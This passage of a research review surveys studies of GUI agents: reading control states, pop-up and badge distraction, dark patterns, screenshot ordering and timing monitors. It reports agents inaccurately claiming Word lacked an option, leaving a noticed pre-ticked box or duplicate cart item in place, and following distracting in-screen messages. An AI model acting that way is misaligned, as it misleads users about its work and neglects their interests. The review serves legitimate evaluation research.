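Many controls have more than two states. *FineState-Bench* (Ji, Yang and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,209 cases from desktop, web and phone software, covering 23 kinds of control such as sliders, tabs and date pickers. Each case specifies an exact target, such as moving a volume slider from 45.2% to 77.7%. The agent marks one point to show where the control is and another to show where to operate it. Four measures score the two points, and the table gives averages across the three platforms.

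| What the measure requires | UGround-7B | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| First point is on the control | 53.0% | 36.4% | 24.8% |
| Second point is on the part that changes the state | 22.8% | 10.0% | 4.3% |
| First point is on the control's position after the change, and the state is right | 36.6% | 13.9% | 6.8% |
| Second point is on the operating part's position after the change, and the state is right | 22.8% | 10.0% | 4.3% |

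The last row shows the main score. UGround-7B, a small model trained to find interface elements, did best, with 22.8% on average and 32.8% on the web. Agents often found the control but missed the part they had to operate. In the slider example, that part was only about 2% of the screen's width.

This mainly tests whether the agent picks the right point on the screen. The default prompt gives both the current and the target state, so the agent doesn't need to read the control. The screenshots are also static, so no software responds to the chosen point. That probably explains why the second and fourth rows are identical, since the exact state almost always counts as reached once the point is in the right place.

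The results with diagnostic hints support the same conclusion. Ji and colleagues had a model describe the target control, including its visible state, and draw a box around the part to operate. They then gave Gemini 2.5 Flash the description, the box or both.

| Hint | Phone | Web | Desktop |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.6% | 11.8% | 0.7% |
| Description only | 17.9% | 11.9% | 0.8% |
| Box only | 26.1% | 24.7% | 13.1% |
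| Both | 29.8% | 27.2% | 15.4% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash produced these hints itself, so in a separate step it could locate many of the targets it missed when asked directly for a point. Even with both hints, it failed at least 70% of the cases on every platform.

Results vary widely between controls. UGround chose the right place to operate 71.8% of switches and 80.0% of tabs, but only 30.6% of checkboxes and no sliders. For drop-down menus, date pickers, colour pickers and several other controls, every model scored zero, even at finding the control. Ji and colleagues interpret this as a persistent weakness in selecting exact values, but a fault in the data or scoring seems more likely, since the same models found many of the other controls. The zeros are therefore weak evidence of whether an agent could use the dashboard's Region menu.

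### Asking about the state directly

Shi, Yu and colleagues (2025) come closer to testing whether models can read a state in *GUI Knowledge Bench*. They marked the relevant element on each screenshot, so the model didn't have to find it, and asked multiple-choice questions about whether something was on, selected or enabled. OpenAI's o3 answered 83.0% correctly, GPT-5-Chat 78.9%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 74.8% and Qwen2.5-VL-7B 53.2%. o3 did almost as well on these questions as on those about what controls do (84.1%), although Shi and colleagues describe state as a particular weakness.

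The team also turned 39 of the benchmark's questions into practical tasks. For example, one question was whether search results were restricted to Japan, and the matching task was to apply that restriction with a single click. Each of the five models tested completed at most 20% of the tasks whose matching questions it had answered correctly. Poor aim could explain much of this gap too.

Printed forms give some evidence about why models misread selections. In *Unchecked and Overlooked*, Turski, Chiliński and Borchmann (2025) tested models and people with 579 questions about ticked and unticked boxes in 88 documents. People scored 97.5 out of 100, while the best model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, scored 83.2 and GPT-4o scored 66.7. On a job form with "Master's" ticked, GPT-4o answered "Bachelor's", the label on the other side of the tick. Models sometimes listed every option, whether ticked or not. Models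 could make similar errors on a settings page, though a scanned form may be harder to read than a modern interface.

### Defaults and familiar procedures

Agents also fall back on common options when the user has asked for something else. Kodandaram, Reddy and colleagues observed this in *Are We There Yet?* (2026), a three-week study of eight blind people who used an agent on their own Windows computers. The participants gave 1,258 commands in 12 programs, and GPT-5 fully completed 52.5% of them.

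Human reviewers examined the 597 unsuccessful attempts and could assign more than one cause to each. They found that in 17.1%, GPT-5 had followed a familiar procedure that didn't fit what was on the screen. It sometimes used steps from Word in OneNote, where they failed. In 68 attempts (11.4%), it had settled for a common default. When users asked for custom page margins, agents sometimes chose "Normal" or "Narrow" instead of opening the dialog for entering measurements. In one run, the agent reported that Word had no matching option, although it did.

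The same tendencies were less common in four other models given the same commands. Together, those models relied on familiar procedures in about 8% of their failures and on defaults in about 5%. However, they ran in freshly opened programs, which may explain part of the difference.

All five received an accessibility tree as well as the screenshot, so illegible text is an unlikely explanation. An agent that chose "Normal" may have misread the current margin, or it may have read the page correctly and let its expectations override the request. The defaults were ordinary settings in office software, unlike the boxes that some websites tick in advance to mislead people.

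### Disabled buttons, selected tabs and active filters

Nobody seems to have published a separate error rate for disabled buttons. Shi and colleagues ask about enabled and disabled controls, but combine them with other states in one score. In one of their examples, a "What's New" panel appeared over a grid of icons in Safari, and GPT-5-Chat and Gemini 2.5 Pro both wrongly answered that it blocked the icons. Gemini reasoned that panels of this kind normally disable whatever is behind them.

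Ji and colleagues' results for tabs show whether an agent can click the right one, but not whether it knows which one is selected. *Do GUI Agents Believe Their Eyes?* (2026) tests what agents believe about selected tabs, switches and text fields when the screenshot disagrees with the page's underlying description. For text, every model tended to accept the description even when it could read the screenshot correctly, so an agent can be wrong about a field whose contents it has read accurately.

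Most of the evidence on filters concerns how agents set them. In *An Illusion of Progress?* (2025), filter and sorting errors made up 57.7% of the failures of Operator, an early web agent from OpenAI. Operator applied the wrong filter or none in these cases, so the figure doesn't show how often an agent overlooks a filter that is already active. Choi and colleagues include mistaken beliefs about filters in their broad category of misunderstood screens, but don't count them separately.

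Some states never appear on the screen. *The GUI Is Not the State* (2026) points out that identical screens can hide different conditions. A filter can also look as if it has worked when it hasn't. In *FocusAgent* (2025), a study of web agents that read shortened versions of pages, one agent had to filter a list of company assets. It saw an empty list and concluded that it had finished, but it had never saved the filter's conditions.

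## How do pop-ups, badges and visual emphasis change what agents do?

Pop-ups and badges often change what agents do, but size and colour seem to explain only part of the effect. An "Overall Pick" badge made agents favour a product even when they read a plain text list instead of a web page. Two small agents coped well with pop-ups that had a "Close" button but much worse when the only button led them away from the task. In other tests, agents noticed a misleading element, such as a pre-ticked box, but left it unchanged.

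### Does the same thing stand out to people and models?

Models can usually detect when one object differs clearly in colour from those around it. *Vision-Language Models Can't See the Obvious* (Dahou, Huynh and colleagues, 2025) tested this with SalBench, a benchmark of 2,514 artificial grids of shapes and 2,001 photographs of everyday objects, each with one object that differs from the rest. The model has to name the features that set that object apart, choosing from three for the grids and seven for the photographs.

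The F1 score runs from 0 to 100 and falls when a model names a wrong feature or leaves out a right one. GPT-4o scored 89.2 on the grids but 47.6 on the photographs. On the grids, its accuracy depended on the feature and the size of the difference.

| What sets the object apart | Large difference | Medium difference | Small difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 99.8% | 100% | 66.1% |
| Orientation | 96.2% | 96.2% | 98.6% |
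| Size | 93.3% | 59.1% | 36.8% |

A size difference counts as large if one object has more than about three times the area of the others. The green number on the dashboard is ten times as tall as its caption, so a model like GPT-4o should easily recognize that it is bigger.

The low score on photographs is weaker evidence of blindness than the paper's title suggests. GPT-4o scored about 90 for colour on photographs too, however many objects they contained. Its average was low because it did badly on features such as size, location and pattern. When another version of the test gave the coordinates of the odd object in the prompt, GPT-4o's score on photographs stayed almost the same, at 47.3. The coordinates should have helped if its main difficulty was finding the object, so it probably had more trouble describing the difference.

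Models in SalBench are also told to look for the odd object, so the results can't show whether a bright button would distract an agent from another task. The models tested date from 2024.

### Distraction on a single screen

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024) were among the first to measure distraction directly, in *Caution for the Environment*. They made 1,198 screenshots, each with a goal for the agent and something irrelevant that suggested a different action. The screenshots covered four scenarios: a pop-up box over a shop's home page, an invented result in a list of search results, an invented product among recommendations, and chat messages that told the reader to do something else. They classed each answer as correct, distracted or invalid (matching no available action).

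GPT-4o followed the distraction in 9% of cases on average, Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 14% and GLM-4v in 28%. To test whether agents were distracted because they had trouble working out what they could do on the screen, Ma and colleagues then gave the models a written list of the available actions along with the screenshot. The table shows GPT-4o's results.

| Scenario | Distracted, screenshot only | Distracted, with list | Correct, screenshot only | Correct, with list |
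|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pop-up box | 6.5% | 26.0% | 86.6% | 73.0% |
| Search results | 2.4% | 15.2% | 94.0% | 84.4% |
| Recommendations | 8.0% | 5.7% | 92.0% | 94.3% |
| Chat | 19.1% | 30.0% | 24.5% | 67.3% |

Listing the options to make them easier to perceive did not remove the distraction, and with pop-ups it made GPT-4o worse. This may be because the list presents "accept the coupon" and "close the box" as equally ordinary options. In chat, GPT-4o followed the messages more often with the list, but it also chose correctly far more often, because the list made many previously invalid answers valid. On pop-ups, Claude's distracted answers rose from 12% to 22% while its correct answers stayed at about 77%, so the list mostly turned invalid answers into distracted ones.

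The effect also varied between models. The same kind of list cut GLM-4v's distraction rate on search results from 36.4% to 3.2%, which suggests that this model had trouble identifying its options without one.

None of these distractions was malicious, but attackers can design on-screen content deliberately to redirect an agent.

### Interruptions during a task

An agent tested on a single screenshot has no chance to recover from a mistake. Later tests interrupt agents while they work on a live Android device. *D-GARA* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) interrupted 152 tasks in popular apps with low-battery warnings, lost connections, permission requests, update prompts and crashes. *Are Android GUI Agents Robust Against Runtime Anomalies?* (Gan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) introduced AnTrap, which has 236 tasks and ten kinds of disturbance. Its "external interruptions" are unexpected windows,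 system alerts and jumps to another app. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed.

| Study | Who did the tasks | Undisturbed | With interruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 80.3% | 68.4% |
| Chen and colleagues | GPT-4o | 69.1% | 60.5% |
| Chen and colleagues | AgentCPM-GUI-8B | 59.9% | 27.0% |
| Gan and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.2% | 64.8% |
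| Gan and colleagues | Gemini 3 Pro | 72.9% | 61.9% |
| Gan and colleagues | GPT-5.4 | 65.3% | 55.1% |
| Gan and colleagues | People | 94.1% | 94.1% |

The newer models still lost about ten percentage points, while people lost nothing. AnTrap counts a task as completed if any of three attempts succeeds, so an agent with only one attempt would probably do worse.

A pop-up can lower an agent's success rate without attracting the agent. D-GARA compares interruptions that have two buttons, such as "Install Now" and "Close", with interruptions that have only the first. With both buttons, Qwen2.5-VL-7B completed 96.2% of the tasks it could do undisturbed. With only the first, it completed 41.3%. AgentCPM-GUI-8B fell from 82.4% to 9.3%. These agents could usually dismiss a box but had trouble when they had to complete a detour and then return to the original task.

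In one run, the app crashed after GPT-4o typed a search term. GPT-4o reopened the app, returned to the search page and clicked the search button without retyping the term, although the box now contained the app's own suggestions. Chen and colleagues think GPT-4o relied more on the written history of its earlier actions than on what was on the screen. If so, this was an omission, since the changed text was visible.

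Some of the losses in D-GARA are probably ordinary variation between runs. GPT-4o completed 105 tasks undisturbed and 92 with interruptions, but only 70 tasks were in both groups. With interruptions, it failed 35 tasks it had completed undisturbed and completed 22 it had previously failed. Interruptions are unlikely to help, so most of those 22 gains look like luck, and bad luck presumably explains some of the 35 losses.

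*GUI-Robust* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports a steeper fall on websites and Windows programs. UI-TARS-1.5-7B completed 21.6% of ordinary tasks but only 4.7% of tasks with one of seven problems, which include advertisements, cookie notices, login pages and slow loading. This is weak evidence about pop-ups in particular, because the results combine all seven problems and the two groups contained different tasks. Some of the problem tasks also required the agent to wait or call for human help, and every step had to match one recorded solution. The general-purpose models completed almost no ordinary tasks, so their scores had little room to fall.

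Gan and colleagues conclude that reasoning doesn't make agents more robust, based on the average over all ten kinds of disturbance. Their results for external interruptions look slightly more favourable to reasoning. In three of four pairs of otherwise similar models, the version that reasons before acting lost fewer points than the version that doesn't. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the reasoning version lost 3.4 points and the other lost 14.0.

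Training with interruptions helped more clearly. GUI-Owl-7B, a small open model, initially completed 43.2% of the interrupted tasks. Further training on undisturbed tasks raised this only to 45.3%, while training with interruptions raised it to 54.2%. This suggests that part of the weakness comes from training on screens where nothing unexpected happens.

### "Sponsored" and "Overall Pick"

Unlike a pop-up, which gets in the way of the task, a product label is part of the information an agent should weigh. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) measured how much such labels matter. They built a mock online shop that showed eight products in two rows of four and asked an agent to choose one for a typical person.

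The team generated 500 versions of the page for each of eight product categories, shuffling the products' positions, changing their prices, ratings and review counts, and assigning labels at random. The labels included "Sponsored", which means the seller has paid for the listing, and "Overall Pick", an endorsement by the shop. Because the labels were random, differences in product quality can't explain their effect.

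The team then estimated how much each feature added to a product's appeal. If a product starts with a 10% chance of selection and a label adds β to its appeal, its new chance is

0.1 × exp(β) / (0.1 × exp(β) + 0.9).

For Claude Sonnet 4, the "Overall Pick" badge had a β of 1.06. Since exp(1.06) is about 2.89, the product's chance becomes

0.289 / 1.189 ≈ 24.3%.

The table shows what happens to the same 10% chance under three separate changes.

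| Model | "Sponsored" label | "Overall Pick" badge | Rating 0.1 higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8.9% | 24.3% | 15.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 8.0% | 19.9% | 20.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.9% | 42.6% | 16.0% |

Agents used the "Sponsored" label, which is qualifying information. This is evidence against the claim that they generally ignore small labels beside more prominent content. The prompt probably helped, because it told the agent to examine the entire screenshot and identify every product's attributes. It was much closer to Shin's open instruction than to the narrow one under which GPT-4o did not mention a collapsed lung.

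The average effect doesn't show how often an agent noticed the label. A fall from 10% to 8% could mean that the agent slightly penalized every sponsored product, or that it missed most of the labels and rejected the few products whose labels it noticed. For Claude, the effect was small and only just statistically significant.

Visual prominence can't fully explain the badge's effect, because the agents still strongly favoured "Overall Pick" products and penalised "Sponsored" ones when they received the products as a text list without images. They seem to have responded to what the words mean. That may be sensible on a real shopping site, where a shop's endorsement could reflect low return rates or good reviews. The badge carried no information in this experiment, but the agents couldn't have known that.

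All three models also preferred items in the top row, but they differed in which columns they favoured. For Claude and GPT-4.1, moving an item from the bottom row to the top offset roughly a doubling of its price. This preference is separate from the regions where some models miss their clicks, and it also appeared in the text list as a preference for certain ranks. An instruction to ignore position made little difference. When the prompt also told agents to prioritise price, the badge had less influence, so stating more clearly what the user wants can reduce a label's effect.

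Agents also sometimes failed to act on small differences that should have decided the choice. In a separate test where the products were identical except that one was rated 0.1 points higher, Claude Sonnet 4 chose a lower-rated one 28.7% of the time. It may have overlooked the rating or let position outweigh it.

### Designs that mislead people

Dark patterns are interface designs that steer people into choices they did not intend, such as sharing data or buying extras. *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents* (Ersoy, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested six web agents on four mock websites. One dark pattern added a warranty to the shopping cart without asking. Another was a cookie notice with a prominent blue "Accept All Cookies" button, where refusing took several clicks.

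When the site had one such design, agents fell for it in 41% of runs on average. All six agents used GPT-4o in these runs. The table's first two results columns come from the study, and the last two are calculated from its figures.

| Agent | Fell for the design | Completed the task and avoided it | Completed the task | Fell for it, among completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skyvern | 72.3% | 15.9% | 56.4% | 72% |
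| BrowserUse | 69.3% | 13.6% | 59.8% | 77% |
| DoBrowser | 46.2% | 16.3% | 45.8% | 64% |
| VisualWebArena | 31.4% | 12.9% | 18.6% | 31% |
| WebArena | 14.9% | 17.9% | 22.9% | 22% |
| Agent-E | 12.1% | 21.6% | 29.9% | 28% |

The more capable agents fell for dark patterns more often. Ersoy and colleagues watched recordings of 50 runs in which a weaker agent failed the task but avoided the dark pattern. In most of them, the agent got stuck or gave up before the dark pattern could affect it, so the weaker agents' low rates are not a sign of caution. No agent both completed the task and avoided the dark pattern in more than 22% of runs.

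Getting stuck can't be the full explanation, though, because the weaker agents also fell for fewer designs in the last column, which includes only completed tasks. They may have completed mainly the tasks in which the design was easy to ignore, such as an advertisement at the edge of the page. A fair comparison would use only tasks that every agent completed.

It is also hard to tell how much visual emphasis contributed. The cookie notice's accept button is bright, but it is also faster to use, since accepting takes one click and refusing takes several. An agent looking for the quickest way to continue would accept even if both buttons were grey. Some of the agents read the page's code rather than a screenshot, so colour has little effect on them. Adding screenshots to the code made BrowserUse and WebArena more susceptible but DoBrowser less so.

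Warnings helped only partly. In a small follow-up, the researchers added advice to the prompt, ranging from a general caution to instructions for avoiding the specific design on the site. Even with those specific instructions, the agents fell for the design in 43% of runs.

### Noticing a ticked box and leaving it ticked

In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether six agents noticed dark patterns as well as whether they avoided them. They built a separate website for each of 16 patterns. Four of the agents were general models connected to a browser: GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The other two, OpenAI's Operator and Anthropic's computer-use agent, were commercial products built to operate software.

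The researchers then gave 22 people the same tasks. Each person did eight alone and supervised Operator on the other eight. The percentages show how often people avoided the design.

| Design | What the agents did | People alone | People supervising |
|---|---|---|---|
| One option given visual emphasis | All six avoided it | 90.9% | 100% |
| Details hidden until later, such as an extra item in the cart | The four general models fell for it; the two products avoided it | 70.0% | 100% |
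| Box ticked in advance | The four general models fell for it; the two products paused to ask | 33.3% | 80.0% |
| Confusingly worded question | Three general models fell for it; Gemini avoided it; the two products paused to ask | 45.5% | 81.8% |
| Important information disguised as irrelevant | Claude 3.7, DeepSeek and Gemini fell for it; the two products paused to ask | 20.0% | 33.3% |

Visual emphasis was among the least effective designs. It failed with every agent and nearly every person, although the study tested only one example of it. Hidden information and convenient defaults worked much better on both agents and people.

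An agent could avoid a design without recognising it. No agent explicitly identified more than six of the 16 designs in its written reasoning. Agents often avoided a design because they chose the first or cheapest product for unrelated reasons. They might not avoid it if the page put the manipulative option first.

The opposite happened with the ticked box, which Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek both mentioned in their reasoning but did not untick. One of them wrote that the box was "already checked, so I don't need to interact with that one". In the shopping task, Claude 3.7 noticed a duplicate item in the cart and went to checkout anyway. A clearer screenshot would not have prevented these errors, because the agents had already read the relevant content. Tang and colleagues think the agents put finishing the task ahead of protecting the user. That fits these examples, but an agent's written reasons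 may not be the real causes of its actions.

Agents and people failed on similar designs, apparently for different reasons. People skimmed the page or accepted a request because other websites had made it seem normal. Seven in ten people noticed the extra item in the cart and dealt with it, but none of the four general models did.

### What oversight adds

Tang and colleagues report that supervision helped with 14 of the 16 designs, but their table shows improvements for ten, ties at 100% for four and worse results for two. When a site misleadingly suggested that visitors had to create an account, people avoided this design 40% of the time when alone but only 25% when supervising. Each percentage comes from about ten to twelve people, so one person can change it by eight to ten points.

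The improvement also doesn't show that supervisors read the page more carefully. They watched recordings of Operator and could stop a task they disliked, and stopping counted as avoiding the design. Many stopped when the agent did something unexpected, such as skipping the terms and conditions. Supervisors reported noticing no manipulation in 66% of cases, compared with 59% when they worked alone. Several looked only at the product Operator had selected.

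Operator itself fell for none of the 16 designs. It avoided 11 and paused to let the user decide on the other five, which included the ticked box, the confusing question and the disguised information. Pausing protects users only if they notice the problem, and two-thirds of the supervisors did not notice it in the disguised information design.

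## Can agents tell what has changed since the last screenshot?

Agents can usually tell whether a screenshot belongs to their current task, but they are much less reliable at telling which of two screenshots came later. *Desktop-Delta Bench* (Pillai, Nayak and Chen, 2026) tested eight models on putting desktop screenshots in order, and the best model got about 65% of the sets right. An agent that misses a change may repeat a click that has already worked, or carry on after a click that failed.

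### What a screenshot leaves out

Pillai and colleagues describe the state of a desktop at time t as five parts:

s_t = (v_t, h_t, p_t, r_t, c_t)

The first part, v_t, is what the screen shows. The second, h_t, is hidden application state, including the clipboard, keyboard focus and any unsaved edits. The third, p_t, is the saved files, and the fourth, r_t, covers which programs are running or frozen. The last, c_t, is the task itself, including later corrections and safety limits.

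Different interface states can look almost the same in a screenshot. A saved and an unsaved document may differ by one character in the title bar. A frozen dashboard can look just like a working one whose numbers have not changed.

Better vision can't recover information that isn't in the screenshot, so the agent has to remember what it did or take a step that reveals the state, such as closing and reopening the file.

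### Putting three screenshots in order

The team recorded people doing 50 office tasks on Linux, in about 15 applications. The ordering test has 463 sets of three shuffled screenshots, taken seconds or minutes apart. In 358 sets, all three come from one recording. The other 105 sets each include a decoy from a different recording, which stands in for an old window or the wrong file. The model has to identify any decoy and put the other screenshots in order. It isn't told whether a set contains a decoy, so there are 12 possible answers and a random guess is right 8.3% of the time.

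Gemini 3.6 Flash had the highest exact-match rates, at 65.1% without a decoy and 65.7% with one. The team retried items up to three times and kept the best result, so the rates might be lower with a single attempt. The table shows results at the higher of two reasoning settings, with a description of the task in the prompt. Its last column is calculated from the published rates.

| Model | Ordered all three (no decoy) | Found the decoy | Found it and ordered the other two | Ordered the other two, once it had found the decoy |
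|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 62.0% | 96.2% | 64.8% | 67% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.5% | 92.4% | 54.3% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 54.7% | 97.1% | 51.4% | 53% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 41.1% | 54.3% | 33.3% | 61% |
| MiniMax M3 | 34.9% | 87.6% | 46.7% | 53% |

Opus 4.8 found nearly every decoy but put the other two screenshots in the right order only slightly more often than chance. Those pairs may have been unusually hard, because Opus did much better than chance on the full sets of three. Even so, an agent that can recognise which screenshots belong to its task can still act on an old one.

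GLM-4.6V and MiniMax M3 tended to repeat the order in which they received the screenshots. They did this in 38% to 46% of their wrong answers and reversed the order in at most 5.5%. The four closed models repeated the order in 13% to 20% of their wrong answers, which is about what evenly spread mistakes would produce. A real harness normally supplies screenshots in the right order, so repeating it would often do no harm, but a model could then appear to follow events without having compared the images.

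Averaged over all models and settings, describing the task raised the share of decoys the models found by 6.9 percentage points but lowered the share of decoy-free sets they ordered exactly right by 2.2 points. The description helped all eight models on recordings that involved hidden state, such as saving a file and reopening it, but hurt all eight on recordings where the person had to choose the right source, such as the latest version of a memo.

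The hidden-state recordings were about as hard as the rest. Without the task description, Gemini ordered 62.7% of them correctly, compared with 63.8% overall. But reviewers discarded any set without a single defensible order, so the test excludes cases where the order can't be determined from the screenshots. All eight models did worst when something changed partway through a task, such as a late cancellation. Gemini ordered 47.7% of those sets correctly.

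### Working out what happened in between

The second test has 1,550 pairs of screenshots, taken just before and just after a single action. The model has to name the kind of action and give its details. Clicks make up 71% of the pairs, so the main score, an F1 score from 0 to 1, gives each kind of action equal weight.

The best scores were 0.96 for clicks and 0.95 for typing, but only 0.76 for drags and 0.66 for keyboard commands. No model recovered the exact keys in more than 46.4% of the keyboard cases. Many shortcuts leave little trace on the screen, so the low keyboard scores may be due as much to the screenshots as to the models. Reviewers again removed ambiguous examples, keeping only 57% of the candidate pairs.

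An agent normally knows which action it issued, so it rarely faces this exact problem. The test is more useful for measuring whether a model can recognise an action's effect.

### The same question on websites

In *EvoGUI*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested 28 models on 3,000 questions they built from recordings of people using websites. Gemini 3 Flash did best. It put three to five screenshots in the correct order 58.3% of the time and identified the action between two screenshots 75.0% of the time. The second figure fell to 65.4% when it also had to supply any typed text or selected option.

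A third test is to pick which of two screens came immediately after a given screen, so guessing would score 50%. The difficulty depended heavily on where the wrong screen came from.

| Source of the wrong option | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.4 | Qwen3-VL-235B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A different recording | 99.7% | 97.0% | 97.3% |
| The same site or application | 83.2% | 70.9% | 71.5% |
| Later in the same task | 67.9% | 58.3% | 41.7% |

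When the wrong option was a later screen from the same task, 25 of the 28 models scored below 60%. As in the desktop results with decoys, models could tell which task a screen belonged to but not where it fell in the sequence. The absolute scores aren't comparable because the website test used different models and up to five screenshots.

It also shrank every image to 512 pixels on the longer side, which would leave the caption on a 4K dashboard about three pixels tall. Yang and colleagues repeated the tests at 1,024 pixels with eight Qwen models. All eight got better at identifying actions and seven at ordering, but they did not consistently improve at telling the next screen from a later one. Blurred text explains only part of the difficulty.

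### When the screen changes during reasoning

In the cases discussed so far, the screen stayed still while the model answered, but in real use it may change. *Benchmarking Living-Screen-Native GUI Agents on Short-Video Platforms* (2026) gives the simplest case, a video that keeps playing while the agent does nothing. *One Step, Four Clocks* (2026) points out that most agents don't revise an unfinished decision if the screen changes while they are reasoning.

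*Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* (Su, Shao and colleagues, 2026) cites an average of 6.51 seconds between observing and acting on OSWorld, which is long enough for the screen to change. After acting, OSWorld's official agent scripts wait a fixed time, from 0 to 10 seconds. If the wait is too short, the next screenshot can show a half-loaded page, and if it is too long, the agent can miss a message that appears briefly.

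Su and colleagues call an action stale if it was valid on the agent's screenshot but the screen changed before the agent carried it out, and a screenshot premature if it was taken before the screen settled. With an ordinary loop on OSWorld, they counted 17.4% of steps as stale and 9.6% as premature. The 17.4% figure overstates the danger to clicks because it includes any sizeable change anywhere on the screen. The area around the target changed in only 1.2% of targeted actions. A change elsewhere could still make an answer wrong if it affected a caption the agent was relying on.

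Outdated information can also come from the harness. *Understanding Tool-Mediated Interaction Failures in Agentic GUI Software* (2026) traces 26.3% of the failures it examined to screen evidence that was nonexistent, stale or not tied to the live target. One desktop agent's tool always reported a screen of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, whatever the actual size.

### Capturing what happens between steps

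*Agent-Computer Observation Interfaces Enable Dynamic Computer Use* (Li and Shi, 2026) presents a system that keeps observing between actions. It samples the screen about three times a second and passes up to five changed frames to the model at the next step. It also transcribes speech and prompts the model to write a short description of anything new. The description stays in the agent's history after the images are removed.

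They tested it on 100 browser tasks that involve movement or sound, such as counting how many reviews in a rotating display mention a certain word. The number of tasks completed rose from 38 to 82 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, from 21 to 69 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and from 37 to 57 for GPT-5.4. The table shows Claude's results as the parts are added one at a time.

| What Claude received | Tasks solved, out of 100 |
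|---|---|
| Ordinary screenshots and a history of its steps | 38 |
| Also a text list of the page's elements | 57 |
| Also frames from between steps | 58 |
| Also speech transcripts | 64 |
| Also its own written descriptions | 82 |

The extra frames added one task by themselves. The largest single gain came from the element list, which has nothing to do with timing.

Li and Shi credit the written descriptions with making the extra frames useful, because Claude completed ten fewer tasks when the frames were removed from the complete system. But the results by category suggest that the descriptions mainly helped with speech. When Claude began writing them, its score on the four categories built around speech rose from 18 to 37 out of 40, while its score on the other six fell from 46 to 45 out of 60. These results are therefore weak evidence that describing the screen makes a model read it better.

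The retest by Su and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They removed the element list and used 49 of the tasks that need no sound. With two other models, the system did slightly worse than ordinary screenshots, scoring 37.4% against 39.5% with one and 34.0% against 34.7% with the other. It also captured few extra frames on some of these pages.

The drawbacks vary by model. Claude used half as many tokens per task because it needed fewer steps, but its average time rose from 41 to 46 seconds. GPT-5.4's time nearly doubled, from 27 to 51 seconds. Claude also solved only two of ten games, down from five, probably because the extra work slowed its reactions. Gemini 3 Flash solved 12 fewer tasks with the additional images, and a follow-up test suggested that they made its actions less accurate regardless of what they showed.

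So for the screen, this system mostly supplies images the agent would not otherwise have seen. It would also miss small changes, because it skips a frame if less than 1% of the pixels have changed. The dashboard's whole caption covers only about 0.1% of the screen, so the agent would see a new caption only in its next ordinary screenshot.

### A watcher that can interrupt

The system in *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch*, called NightWatch, decides when the agent should look. A small model with 0.8 billion parameters monitors the screen and answers fixed questions, such as whether a new dialog has appeared or the page is still loading. Simple rules turn its answers into three interventions:

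- If a dialog, an error or a new page appears while the agent is reasoning, NightWatch stops the reasoning and restarts it with a new screenshot.
- If the target has moved or disappeared, it cancels the click.
- Once the screen has settled after an action, it ends the wait.

In one run, a second server on a dashboard turned red while the agent was still reasoning about the first. NightWatch interrupted the agent, which dealt with the new alarm in time.

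The clearest gain is speed. On 100 OSWorld tasks with MiMo-V2.6-Flash, time spent outside the model's reasoning fell from 197 to 133 seconds per task, and total time fell by 8%. Success was about the same, at 68.0% against 66.3%.

On the 49 moving web tasks, success rose from 39.5% to 44.2%, but this is weak evidence of an improvement. The number of tasks solved in at least one of three runs didn't change, and a second agent, Qwen3.8-27B, didn't improve. When the team rebuilt the baseline, a fixed wait, in their own software, it scored 33.3%, so the two versions of the baseline differed by more than the reported gain. The effect on clicks is clearer. Without the ability to cancel, 15.9% of targeted actions went to a place that had changed, compared with 3.6% for the full system.

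NightWatch needs a graphics processor to run the watcher, and its interruptions waste about 2.5 seconds of reasoning per task. It raises the cost of using the main model by less than 3%. It can't help when the screen changes faster than the agent can think. Every run failed on 21 of the 49 web tasks, both with and without NightWatch.

This only gives the agent more recent screenshots. The main model and its prompt stay the same, so an agent that overlooks a caption in an old screenshot can just as easily overlook it in a new one.

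### Marking the changes before judging them

Some agents include a separate checking step, in which a model compares the screens before and after an action and judges whether the action worked. Ma, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Reflection with Action-Induced Visual Differences for Desktop GUI Agents*, examined 223 failed OSWorld runs by an agent built on GUI-Owl-32B. Wrong judgments at this step caused 61 of the failures. In 43, the checking model missed or misread a change, and in the other 18 it identified the changes correctly but drew the wrong conclusion.

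Their method first compares the two screenshots pixel by pixel and draws numbered red boxes around the areas that differ. The model then describes each change and discards irrelevant ones, such as the clock advancing. The prompt for this step includes where the agent clicked but not why, so that the model won't simply report the expected result. A second call adds the purpose of the click, and the model judges whether the action succeeded.

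In one task, the agent had to turn the "2" in "H2O" into a subscript. The ordinary checker missed the small text cursor that appeared after a click, so the agent clicked the same spot four times and failed. With the new method, the agent detected the cursor and finished the task.

Failures caused by missed or misread changes fell from 43 to 14, while those caused by wrong conclusions fell only from 18 to 13. Across four models, the success rate rose by an average of 5.9 percentage points on OSWorld and 5.0 on a Windows benchmark. Average time per task rose by 16% and 13% on the two benchmarks respectively, and token use by 15% and 18%.

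This method improves how the agent reads screenshots, because the agent gets no newer one and makes better use of the two it has. The boxes alone barely raised GUI-Owl's success rate, from 37.9% to 38.1%. Describing the changes before judging them raised it to 42.1% without boxes and 44.8% with them. Part of that gain may come from the extra model call.

Even when the checker read the screen more accurately, it sometimes misjudged what it saw. In one run it noticed that a file's name had become "export.jpg.jpg" but dismissed the duplicate extension as harmless, and the task failed.

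The boxes also cover only what has changed. If "Updated 3 days ago" is on the dashboard both before and after a click, it gets no box, and nothing directs the model to describe it. A save that changes no pixels gets no box either. The prompt lets the checker assume success in the rare case where a correct action has no visible effect.

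## How well do agents read dashboards, charts and gauges?

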